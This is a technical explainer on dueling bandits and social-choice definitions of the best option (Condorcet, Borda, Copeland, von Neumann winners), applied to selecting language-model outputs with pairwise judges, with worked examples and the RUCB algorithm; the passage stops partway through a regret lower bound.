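# Dueling Bandits and the Choice Between Condorcet and Borda Winners in Selecting Language-Model Outputs

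## Learning from comparisons of two options at a time

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm must find the best of several options only by comparing two at a time. The comparisons are noisy, so repeating one can give a different result. The problem comes from research on search engines, but it now also describes a common situation in work on language models, where a judge (a person or another model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

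One reason to ask a judge for comparisons instead of scores is that people are bad at giving scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 workers each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Each worker was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numerical answers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the mistakes. On distances between cities, the workers who compared got 17% wrong, while those who gave numbers got 46% wrong and took more than three times as long. The difference in error was small on advertising taglines (29% for comparing against 31% for scoring), where there is no right answer and "error" means disagreement among workers. Comparing had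 lower error and took less time on all seven tasks.

This is a little surprising, since two scores can always be sorted, so scores should contain at least as much information as comparisons. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. But a comparison yields only one bit, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, so comparisons are better overall only if they are sufficiently less noisy.

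The evidence is more mixed for language models as judges. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses. The model gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs when scoring each from 0 to 100, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when asked directly which was better. The direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate on pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels did not. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) estimates that separate scores need about seven judge calls per candidate to be as reliable as comparisons are with 1.6.

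By contrast, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote a judge's rejected responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without improving their substance. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared two responses and in 9% when it scored each one separately. The judges were Llama and Qwen models, all weaker than GPT-5. On pairs designed to be equally good, the same models called a tie at most 7.3% of the time when comparing, whereas their separate scores tied at least 84.6% of the time. This tendency to pick a winner is useful when the responses do differ in quality.

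Landesberg's own stricter test, which used four candidates and counted the tokens spent, also produced evidence against comparing every pair. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the advantage of comparisons in paper review to where the judge places its scores on the scale, not to how it orders the papers. The case for comparisons is therefore fairly strong for people, but for models it depends on the judge and on how close the candidates are.

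### Arms, duels and the preference matrix

Researchers call each option an *arm*, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which gives the field its name. A *duel* is one noisy comparison of two arms, and its only result is which arm the judge preferred. The *preference matrix* P has a row and a column for every arm, and its entry P(i,j) is the probability that arm i wins a duel against arm j. One arm must win, so P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and by convention P(i,i) = 1/2. If the judge may also declare a tie, a simple fix is to give each arm half a point. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) notes that this is equivalent, on average, to choosing the winner by a coin toss.

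The learner, the algorithm that chooses which duels to hold, does not know P at the start. The standard theory assumes that P stays fixed and that the outcome of one duel does not affect the next. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) also treats a harder version in which P may change from round to round. When the judges are people, the noise in the outcomes often comes from disagreement among them, and P(i,j) is then the share who prefer i. A language model that always returns the same verdict on the same input has no such noise, so repeating a duel is useful only if something varies, such as the order of the two answers or the judging model.

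Because of the noise, one duel settles very little. Suppose arm i beats arm j with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is the *gap* between the two. Hold n duels and pick whichever arm won more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of picking the wrong arm to exp(−2nΔ²). To push that chance below 5%, this bound asks for:

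| Probability that i beats j | Gap Δ | Duels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | about 15,000 |

The bound is somewhat pessimistic, but the number of duels needed does grow as 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ quadruples it. Almost every method in this field uses most of its duels on closely matched options.

### From search rankings to bandits

Yue and Joachims (2009) named the problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. They wanted a search engine to improve from its users' clicks. Clicks make poor scores, because people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not those results are relevant. But earlier work had found that an engine can use clicks to compare two rankings by interleaving them into one page of results and checking which ranking's results get more clicks.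 Yue and Joachims treated the possible ranking functions as points in a continuous space. Their algorithm keeps a current function, tries a small random change to it, and moves in that direction if the changed version wins the comparison.

A version with a finite list of K arms appeared at the same time, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* by Yue, Broder and colleagues. Their example is a company that installs a search system with K built-in ranking functions on its internal network and has to use clicks to find which function works best on its documents. Most later work uses this finite setting.

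In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner pulls one arm and sees a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. Average rewards can always be ranked, and the best arm is the one with the highest average. A dueling learner never sees a reward, even for the two arms it has just compared, so it can't directly observe how much reward it lost by choosing badly. Pairwise preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is why there are several definitions of the winner.

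### Two things a learner might want

Suppose for now that everyone agrees on which arm is best. A learner can then pursue one of two goals.

One goal is low *regret*, the total loss from using inferior arms while learning. An arm's gap is the probability that the best arm beats it, minus 0.5. In the usual definition, the regret of a duel is the average of its two arms' gaps. If the best arm beats u with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.9, a duel between u and v adds (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 to the regret, and a duel between the best arm and u adds 0.05. Dueling the best arm against itself adds no regret but also gives no information, so a learner keeps playing that duel once it has settled on which arm is best.

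The other goal is *best-arm identification*. The learner holds duels until it has enough evidence, then stops and names the arm it judges best. Its choice must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is an error rate fixed in advance. The aim is to use as few duels as possible, and a duel between two terrible arms counts the same as any other. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) and *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) both study this problem but define the best arm differently.

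The right goal depends on whether users see the options being compared. The operator of a live search engine should worry about regret, since users see every poor ranking. Someone who picks one of several drafted answers before showing any of them can run as many duels between poor answers as needed, because these use only the judge's time.

The two goals are closely related. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, most algorithms for low regret first identify the best arm and then commit to it. For a total of T duels, the learner can set δ = 1/T. A wrong identification then has probability at most 1/T and adds regret at most proportional to T, so it increases the average regret by only a constant.

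### When one score per arm is enough

The simplest way to guarantee a sensible "best" is to assume that a hidden score for each arm drives all the duels. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each arm i a positive strength w(i) and sets

P(i,j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

If s(i) = log w(i) is the score of arm i, the same formula becomes P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))), the logistic function of the difference in scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

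If three arms have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the first beats the second with probability 2/3, and the second beats the third with probability 2/3. Under the model, these two probabilities determine the probability for the remaining pair. Each corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, and the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so the first arm must beat the third with probability 4/5. This is a strong assumption, but it means the model needs few parameters. With 16 arms, 15 score differences determine all 120 pairwise probabilities.

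Under this model, the arm with the highest score wins by two different standards. Call it arm 1.

- It beats every other arm. For any arm j, the difference s(1) − s(j) is positive, and the logistic function of a positive number is above 1/2.
- It has the highest average win rate. Compare arm 1 with a rival j. Against any third arm k, arm 1 does better than j, because s(1) − s(k) is larger than s(j) − s(k) and the logistic function is increasing. In their own duel arm 1 is also ahead. Every term in arm 1's average is therefore larger than the matching term in j's.

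In the example, the average win rates are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, in the same order as the strengths. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that whenever the model is true, ranking arms by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by score. The average has to include all opponents, because if some pairs never meet, an arm can look good just from having had easy opponents.

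The argument only requires that a better arm does better against every opponent, so the logistic function isn't necessary. This requirement is met under *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if i ranks above j and j ranks above k, then P(i,k) is at least as large as both P(i,j) and P(j,k). *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that this is equivalent to an arm's chance of winning against any fixed opponent rising with the arm's rank. So the top arm again has both the head-to-head wins and the best average.

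Weaker conditions don't guarantee that the arm that beats every other arm also has the best average. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also defines a moderate form, in which P(i,k) only has to reach the smaller of the other two probabilities, and a weak form, in which it only has to reach 1/2. Both allow an arm to beat every other arm narrowly while a lower-ranked arm beats the rest by wide margins and has a much higher average.

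The choice between notions of "best" therefore matters only when strong transitivity fails. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) reports that it failed in every problem used in its experiments, all of which were built from search rankers. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* shows that with more arms, a smaller departure from Bradley-Terry can make the two rankings disagree.

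### Best-of-n and preference optimization

The question arises in two language-model tasks, and *best-of-n* is the simpler one. A system samples n outputs from a base model for one prompt, a selection rule picks one, and the user sees only that one. The model itself stays the same. The n outputs are the arms, and each call to the judge is a duel. Four outputs make 6 possible pairs, and sixteen make 120. Each new prompt has new outputs and a new preference matrix, so the learner starts from nothing. The judge only needs to tell apart answers to the same prompt. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector returns the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74.

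*Preference optimization* changes the model. In its classic form, developers collect a judge's verdicts on pairs of outputs and fit a reward model, a second network that scores outputs, usually by assuming Bradley-Terry and finding the scores that make the verdicts most likely. They then train the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Unless it is constrained, this training tends to drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base model. This divergence is the average, over outputs y from the trained model, of the logarithm of y's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model comes to favor text that the base model would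 rarely write. For a fixed reward r, the ideal trained model gives each output y a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r(y)/β). If one output scores β higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7. A large β keeps the model close to the base model, while a small β lets it put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring outputs. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and build the same penalty into a loss on the comparisons. In online versions, the judge compares new outputs that the model writes during training. The arms are then all the texts the model could produce, and the outputs that each one is likely to be compared with change as the model changes.

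## What counts as the winner

Without strong transitivity, the arm with the best head-to-head record may not have the best average, and there may be no arm that beats all the others. Voting theory has had this problem since the 18th century, when its founders, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, disagreed about which of two candidates should win an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that both answers have good arguments in their favor.

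### Four definitions

Take K arms with preference matrix P, and say that arm i *beats* arm j if P(i,j) > 1/2.

A *Condorcet winner* is an arm that beats every other arm. There may be none, and there can be at most one, because two such arms would have to beat each other.

A *Copeland winner* is an arm that beats the largest number of other arms. The Copeland score of arm i is

C(i) = the number of arms j with P(i,j) > 1/2.

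Some arm always has the highest score, but several may share it.

The *Borda winner* is the arm with the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of winning against the other arms:

B(i) = Σ P(i,j) / (K − 1), summing over every j other than i.

The Borda score of arm i is the probability that i beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the other arms. A Borda winner always exists too, and ties are less common because the scores are not whole numbers.

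The *von Neumann winner* is a probability distribution w over the arms, not a single arm. It must satisfy

Σ w(i) P(i,j) ≥ 1/2 for every arm j, summing over all i.

A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution *w* over arms such that an arm drawn from *w* beats any fixed opponent at least half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) gave it this name in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, but the idea is older. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Kreweras introduced it and Fishburn developed it in voting theory, where it is called a *maximal lottery*. It is also called a minimax winner or Nash policy.

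Two examples show how these notions differ. In the first, a model writes four answers to a prompt, b, c, d and e. Answer c beats each of the others with probability 0.51, b always beats d and e, and d and e tie. Jamieson and colleagues use nearly the same numbers to argue for the Borda winner. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's answer beats the column's answer.

| | b | c | d | e | Copeland score | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
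|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | – | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| c | 0.51 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.51 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0.49 | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Answer c is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the only Copeland winner and has all of the von Neumann weight. A draw of c wins half the time against c, and any other answer wins less often, so a mixture that includes another answer wins less than half the time. But the Borda winner is b, by a wide margin.

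In the other example, three answers form a cycle. Answer x beats y with probability 0.9, y beats z with probability 0.6, and z beats x with probability 0.7.

| | x | y | z | Copeland score | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 1/7 |
| y | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 | 2/7 |
| z | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.55 | 4/7 |

There is no Condorcet winner, all three answers tie for Copeland winner, and the Borda winner is x. In a cycle of three, each arm's von Neumann weight is proportional to the gap in the duel between the other two. The gap is 0.1 between y and z, 0.2 between z and x, and 0.4 between x and y, so the weights of x, y and z are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. To check them, compute how often a random draw from the mixture wins:

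- against x: (1/7)(0.5) + (2/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.7) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- against y: (1/7)(0.9) + (2/7)(0.5) + (4/7)(0.4) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- against z: (1/7)(0.3) + (2/7)(0.6) + (4/7)(0.5) = 3.5/7 = 0.5

The mixture ties with every answer. The Borda winner x gets the smallest weight because moving weight to x from y would make the mixture lose to z, and moving weight to x from z would make it lose to x.

Cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent, as Halpern and colleagues point out, because a different majority can support each step. But consistent judges alone could not produce this cycle. One person's ranking can include at most two of "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so among consistent judges the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.2, so at least some judges must be inconsistent, perhaps because they look at accuracy in some pairs and at style in others.

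### Head-to-head wins or average wins

The argument for returning the Condorcet winner is that the judge would not usually prefer any other output. The judge would choose c over b 51% of the time, but would not usually choose any output over c. Jamieson and colleagues, who favor Borda, give this as one reason researchers have paid more attention to the Condorcet winner.

A supporter of Condorcet can add that b leads because of d and e. Without those two answers, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for c and 0.49 for b. It is strange for the choice between b and c to depend on whether the model also wrote answers clearly worse than b.

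Borda's supporters can reply that d and e provide useful information about c. If the judges are people and each has a consistent ranking of the four answers, the numbers fit only a population in which 51% rank c first and b second, and the other 49% rank b first and c last. So b is everyone's first or second choice, while almost half consider c the worst answer. Only the duels with d and e reveal this. Jamieson and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that the arms are T-shirt designs, and think it is clear that b should win.

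This fits Halpern and colleagues' general description of Borda as a rule that tends to pick broadly acceptable compromises over polarizing options. They also report the classic objection that such a rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Another limit is that the margins show how many people prefer one answer to another, but not how strongly. If everyone prefers b to d, then P(b,d) = 1 even if everyone thinks b is only slightly better.

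Borda's other advantage is that small errors in the probabilities are less likely to change the winner. An error of at most ε in every entry of P moves each Borda score by at most ε. Since b leads c by 0.32, errors smaller than 0.16 cannot put c ahead, whereas an error just above 0.01 in P(c,b) can make b look like the Condorcet winner. But two Borda scores can also be very close, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that the Borda order is then just as hard to establish. In the three-answer cycle, x leads z by only 0.05.

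The case for b is strong in the four-answer example, but the example is extreme, as Jamieson and colleagues say. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder example, in which each arm is a way of assigning candidates to positions. The Condorcet winner has a Borda score of 0.615, and the Borda winner has 0.64. That lead of 0.025 is a much weaker reason to choose the Borda winner over an arm that beats all the others.

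### When no arm beats every other

Someone who accepts the argument for the Condorcet winner still needs a rule for cycles. One place to start is the *Smith set*, or *top cycle*, which is the smallest nonempty group of arms whose members each beat every arm outside it. In the four-answer example the Smith set is just c, and in the cycle it is all three answers. The Smith set always exists, but a large one hardly narrows the choice. *Tournament solutions* are rules that choose winners using only which arm beats which. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) defines several, including the Smith set and the set of Copeland winners, all of which return only the Condorcet winner if there is one.

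Every Copeland winner belongs to the Smith set. If the set has m members, each of them beats at least K − m arms, while an arm outside it beats at most K − m − 1. The von Neumann winner also puts weight only on members of the Smith set. If a mixture included both members and outsiders, an opponent could play the same mixture without the outsiders and win more than half the time. A mixture of only outsiders would lose to any member of the set. The Borda winner can lie outside the Smith set, as b does.

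In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) defend the Copeland winner as a natural and simple extension of the Condorcet winner. One of their examples is a company that compares many search rankers through costly live experiments. An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one, and they think a company can't accept that risk. A Copeland winner always exists, and it is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

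The weakness of the Copeland score is that it only counts wins, so it can't separate x, y and z, although their margins are very different. Yet a tiny change to a probability near 1/2 can change the score by turning a win into a loss. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, this means the number of duels needed to approximate a Copeland ranking can become arbitrarily large.

Dudík and colleagues argue that the von Neumann winner is the more natural extension, partly because a Copeland winner can lose to an arm that isn't one, and the Copeland winners can even lose as a group. They also construct a five-arm matrix in which arm 4 is the Copeland winner, since it beats three other arms and no other arm beats as many. Arm 4 is also the Borda winner, but it loses to arm 1 three times out of four. The von Neumann winner is an equal mixture of arms 1, 2 and 3, which gives arm 4 no weight and beats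 it with probability 0.517.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives a more abstract argument from *population-consistency*, the requirement that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same outcome, the combined group should choose it too. Several voting theorists consider this the defining property of Borda's rule. But Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that returns a set of winners can be population-consistent and also always pick the Condorcet winner, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) recounts. Mixtures avoid this conflict because a mixture that wins at least half the time against arm j in each group also does so in the combined group, whose preference probabilities are a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* therefore presents the von Neumann winner as one possible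 way to resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

This resolution favors Condorcet more than Borda. In the four-answer example, the von Neumann winner is still c, the choice Borda's supporters object to. This result also depends on the same narrow margin. If P(c,b) fell from 0.51 to 0.49, all of the weight would shift from c to b.

A more practical objection is that a mixture only does well on average. In the cycle, the von Neumann winner returns y in 2 of 7 draws, even though the judge prefers x to y 90% of the time. Good average performance does little for a user who sees a single answer, so randomizing makes more sense for a system that answers many times.

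### Copies of an answer

Language models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. The number of versions depends on the model and on chance, so ideally it shouldn't affect which answer wins. Voting theory has a similar problem with spoilers, where two similar candidates split the votes of the same supporters and both may lose to someone either could have beaten alone. In 1987 Tideman proposed a requirement called *independence of clones*. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) explains that candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and that removing all but one of them should not change the result, except that the remaining clone replaces any clone that had won.

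In duels, a *clone* is an arm that has the same preference probabilities as another arm against all the others. Suppose the model in the three-answer cycle also writes z′, an exact copy of z that ties with it.

| | Borda score before | Borda score after | Copeland score before | Copeland score after | Von Neumann weight before | Von Neumann weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
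| y | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 | 4/7, shared with z′ |
| z′ | – | 0.53 | – | 1 | – | – |

The Borda score of x falls to (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.50, because x usually loses to z and is now compared with it twice. The Borda winner is now z, tied with its copy, instead of x. Further copies of z raise y's score, because y usually beats z. With six copies of z in total, y scores 0.53, z scores 0.51 and x scores 0.39, so y moves from last place to first. Each of the three answers is the Borda winner for some number of copies of z, even though the preferences between them have not changed.

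Adding a single copy of z also changes the Copeland winner, breaking the three-way tie in favor of y, which now has two wins. Dudík and colleagues show a similar effect in a larger example, where the set of Copeland winners changes under each of three ways of counting ties. They consider this a major drawback because their learner chooses among *policies*, rules for picking an action in each situation, and a large collection of policies may contain many that behave identically.

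The von Neumann weights of x and y stay the same, and z's weight of 4/7 can be divided between z and z′ in any way. Since z and z′ have the same chance of winning against every opponent, moving weight from one to the other doesn't affect how often the mixture wins. Having z′ as an opponent adds no new condition, because any mixture that ties with z also ties with z′.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* proves that no rule that returns definite winners can combine this advantage with population-consistency. Among rules that return mixtures, only the von Neumann winner is both population-consistent and *composition-consistent*. Composition-consistency strengthens the clone requirement by also fixing how clones divide their weight.

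Two samples from a language model are rarely exact copies, though, and the guarantee doesn't fully extend to near copies. Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can change the von Neumann winner however close the approximation is. For example, suppose a beats b with probability 0.501, so a has all the weight. Now add a near copy of a, called a′, that beats a with probability 0.501 and loses to b with probability 0.501. The two versions of a differ by at most 0.002 in any preference probability, but the three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a weight of 1/3, including b, which had 0 before. The same thing happens if the probabilities are 0.500001 instead of 0.501.

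This example relies on a near-tie between a and b. With wider margins, a near copy makes much less difference. If z′ in the earlier cycle beats x with probability 0.69 instead of 0.70 and beats y with probability 0.41 instead of 0.40, the total weight of z and z′ rises only from 0.57 to 0.59. Copies that are slightly worse than the original are harmless more generally. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies mixtures that must do well under every preference matrix in a plausible set, and proves that adding models equal or inferior to an existing model does not affect these mixtures.

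Voting data also suggest that the problem is milder in practice than in theory. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, three well-known voting rules that handle exact clones correctly can all fail with approximate ones. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result. This was especially true of the rules that handle exact clones correctly.

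### Choosing the opponents

Adding z′ changed the Borda winner because the Borda score draws an opponent uniformly from the list of arms, and z was now on the list twice. There is no need to draw opponents this way. The *weighted Borda score* of arm i is its average probability of winning against opponents drawn from a stated distribution u:

B(i,u) = Σ u(j) P(i,j), summing over all arms j.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) introduced the weighted Borda score to treat Borda and Condorcet regret in one framework. An arm's score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn from a distribution u. If u is uniform, the Borda winner has the highest score. The arm itself counts as a possible opponent, with which it ties, but this doesn't change the order. If u always selects the Condorcet winner, the Condorcet winner has the highest score,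 because it ties with itself and every other arm is more likely to lose to it than to win. An arm's shortfall from the highest score then equals its gap in the usual definition of Condorcet regret.

Weights can also solve the problem with copies. If z and z′ each count half as much as x and y, the scores are 0.57 for x, 0.40 for y and 0.53 for z, and x wins again. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to fitting a reward model by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions of the response space. It proves that near copies then have little effect on the learned rewards. However, as Halpern and colleagues note, someone must first decide how to measure the similarity of two responses.

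In the four-answer example, the choice between b and c depends entirely on how often the opponent is d or e. Let q be that probability. Against d or e, b wins 0.49 more often than c does. Against b or c, it wins 0.01 less often. So the weighted Borda score of b exceeds that of c by

0.49q − 0.01(1 − q) = 0.5q − 0.01,

which is positive whenever q is above 2%. The Condorcet winner has the higher score only if opponents that are clearly worse than b almost never appear. For language models, a natural choice of u is the distribution that generates the candidates for comparison. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score this way from the start, since under ideal conditions a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks responses in the same order.

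When there is no obvious distribution to use, a cautious player might want to do well against any opponents. Suppose the player chooses a mixture w, and an adversary who knows w chooses the opponent distribution u. The player's chance of winning is the average of B(i,u) over arms i drawn from w. Since this is linear in u, the adversary can do no better with a mixture than with the single most damaging arm. In the cycle, a player who always enters x can expect to face z and win only 30% of the time. Against their own worst opponents, y wins 10% of the time and z wins 40%. The mixture with weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 on x, y and z wins 50% of the time whatever the adversary does.

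No mixture can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because the adversary can copy it and tie. To see why 50% is always possible, let v be the highest win rate the player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the adversary has some distribution u against which no arm wins more often than v. If the player adopts u, it wins at least 1 − v of the time against every arm. Since the player can't guarantee more than v, 1 − v is at most v, so v is at least 1/2 and a von Neumann winner always exists. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) interprets maximal lotteries through the same game and notes that linear programming finds an exact solution efficiently when the preference matrix is known.

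The von Neumann winner is therefore the arm or mixture of arms with the highest weighted Borda score when an adversary picks the weights against it. If the weights are known, mixing has no advantage, since the arm with the highest weighted Borda score does at least as well as any mixture. Preparing for an adversary can also mean winning far fewer duels against some arms. In the four-answer example, it means returning c, which never wins less than 50% of the time, instead of b, which wins 49% of the time in the worst case. But c wins only 51% of its duels against d and e, while b wins all of them.

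## Finding a Condorcet winner

Most dueling-bandit algorithms assume that a Condorcet winner exists and try to find it. If we label the winner arm 1, the gap between it and arm i is Δ(i) = P(1,i) − 1/2. Assuming that some arm beats all the others saves a lot of duels, even though the algorithm still has to find out which arm it is.

### Strong and weak regret

The usual regret, which averages the gaps of the two arms in a duel, is also called *strong regret*. *Weak regret* counts only the smaller gap, so a duel that includes arm 1 adds no weak regret. In the earlier example, where arm 1 beats u with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.9, a duel between u and v adds 0.25 to the strong regret but only 0.1 to the weak regret. Weak regret suits a service that shows users two options and lets them keep the better one, while strong regret suits a service whose users can't discard the worse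 option, as with interleaved search results.

Under weak regret, a learner can keep testing arm 1 against its rivals without adding regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm Winner Stays uses this. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), its expected weak regret is at most of order K², however long it runs. Under strong regret, each further test adds regret, and the strong-regret version of Winner Stays has a bound of order K² + K log T. From here on, "regret" means strong regret.

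### From ordered arms to RUCB

The early algorithms assumed much more than a Condorcet winner. Interleaved Filter, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, keeps one candidate and duels it against all remaining arms, dropping each arm that the candidate clearly beats. If an arm clearly beats the candidate, it becomes the new candidate, and the algorithm also drops every arm that the old candidate was leading. This shortcut is only safe if the arms have a total order, and the analysis also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which often fails on real data. Beat the Mean, by Yue and Joachims, duels each arm against random opponents and repeatedly drops the arm with the lowest average. The Condorcet winner beats every opponent more than half the time, so its true average is never the lowest. But the analysis still assumes a total order, plus a relaxed form of transitivity with a constant γ ≥ 1 that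 the user must supply. Interleaved Filter's regret is at most of order K log T/Δmin, where Δmin is the smallest gap Δ(i). Beat the Mean's bound is γ⁷ times as large, which is 128 times for γ = 2. The later SAVAGE algorithm can work without a total order, but its bound grows as K² log T.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues removed both problems in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, which introduced the RUCB algorithm. RUCB assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists and doesn't need to know T in advance. Each round t has five steps.

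1. For every pair, look up the number of duels so far, N(i,j), and the share of them that i won, p(i,j).
2. Compute an optimistic estimate of each preference probability, U(i,j) = p(i,j) + √(α ln t / N(i,j)), where α is a constant above 1/2. An arm's estimate against itself is 1/2, and pairs that have never met get an estimate above 1/2.
3. Choose a champion c from the pool of arms that could still beat everyone, meaning that U(c,j) is at least 1/2 for every j. If the pool has shrunk to a single arm at some point, and that arm has stayed in the pool ever since, choose it with probability 1/2 and otherwise pick one of the others at random. If the pool is empty, pick any arm at random.
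4. Choose as challenger the arm d with the highest U(d,c). If no other arm reaches 1/2 even on this optimistic estimate, the challenger is c itself.
5. Hold the duel between c and d and add the result to the counts.

Suppose α = 0.51 and an arm has won 3 of its 10 duels against some rival by round 1,000. Its optimistic estimate is 0.3 + 0.59 = 0.89, so it stays in the pool. If it had won 30 of 100, the estimate would be 0.3 + 0.19 = 0.49, and it would leave the pool. But the bonus, the second term in each sum, grows slowly with the round number t. By round 10,000, with no further duels between the two, the estimate rises to 0.52 and the arm may return to the pool. RUCB therefore keeps retesting arms that have lost, but less and less often.

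The choice of challenger keeps these checks cheap. Suppose RUCB duels two inferior arms, with i as champion and j as challenger. Since i was in the pool, U(i,j) is at least 1/2. Since j was the strongest challenger, U(j,i) is at least U(1,i), which is at least 1/2 + Δ(i) as long as the optimistic estimates really are optimistic. So the two estimates sum to at least 1 + Δ(i). The observed shares p(i,j) and p(j,i) sum to exactly 1, and the two bonuses must make up the rest:

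2√(α ln t / N(i,j)) ≥ Δ(i), so N(i,j) ≤ 4α ln t / Δ(i)².

There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so this argument alone gives a regret of order K² log T. The better bound comes from the favorite in step 3. Once arm 1 has dueled itself, it is the only arm left in the pool, and from then on RUCB makes it champion at least half the time. For every later duel between arm 1 and a rival, there is on average at most about one duel between two inferior arms. Arm 1 has only K − 1 rivals, so the total grows as K log T. For α > 1, the expected regret is at most

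A + Σ [2α(Δ(i) + 4Δmax) / Δ(i)²] ln T, summing over every i other than 1,

where Δmax is the largest gap and A depends on the preference matrix but not on T. This is surprisingly good, since the matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries.

In simulations with up to 64 search rankers and 4.5 million duels, RUCB accumulated less than half of SAVAGE's average regret, and its worst run was considerably better than SAVAGE's best. The experiments used α = 0.51, a value covered by the high-probability bound but not the expected-regret bound.

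### How low regret can go

No algorithm can avoid the log T. To keep regret low over T duels, a learner has to reduce its chance of being wrong to about 1/T, and each factor of ten in confidence takes a fixed number of extra duels. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out the exact constant. To rule out arm i, the learner needs about log T / D(i,j) duels between i and some arm j that beats it. Here D(i,j) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability P(i,j) and a fair coin, which is roughly twice the squared gap when the gap is small. Each of these duels adds (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2 to the regret. The learner can choose the cheapest j for each i, so for large T the regret is at least about

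log T × Σ min [(Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / (2D(i,j))],

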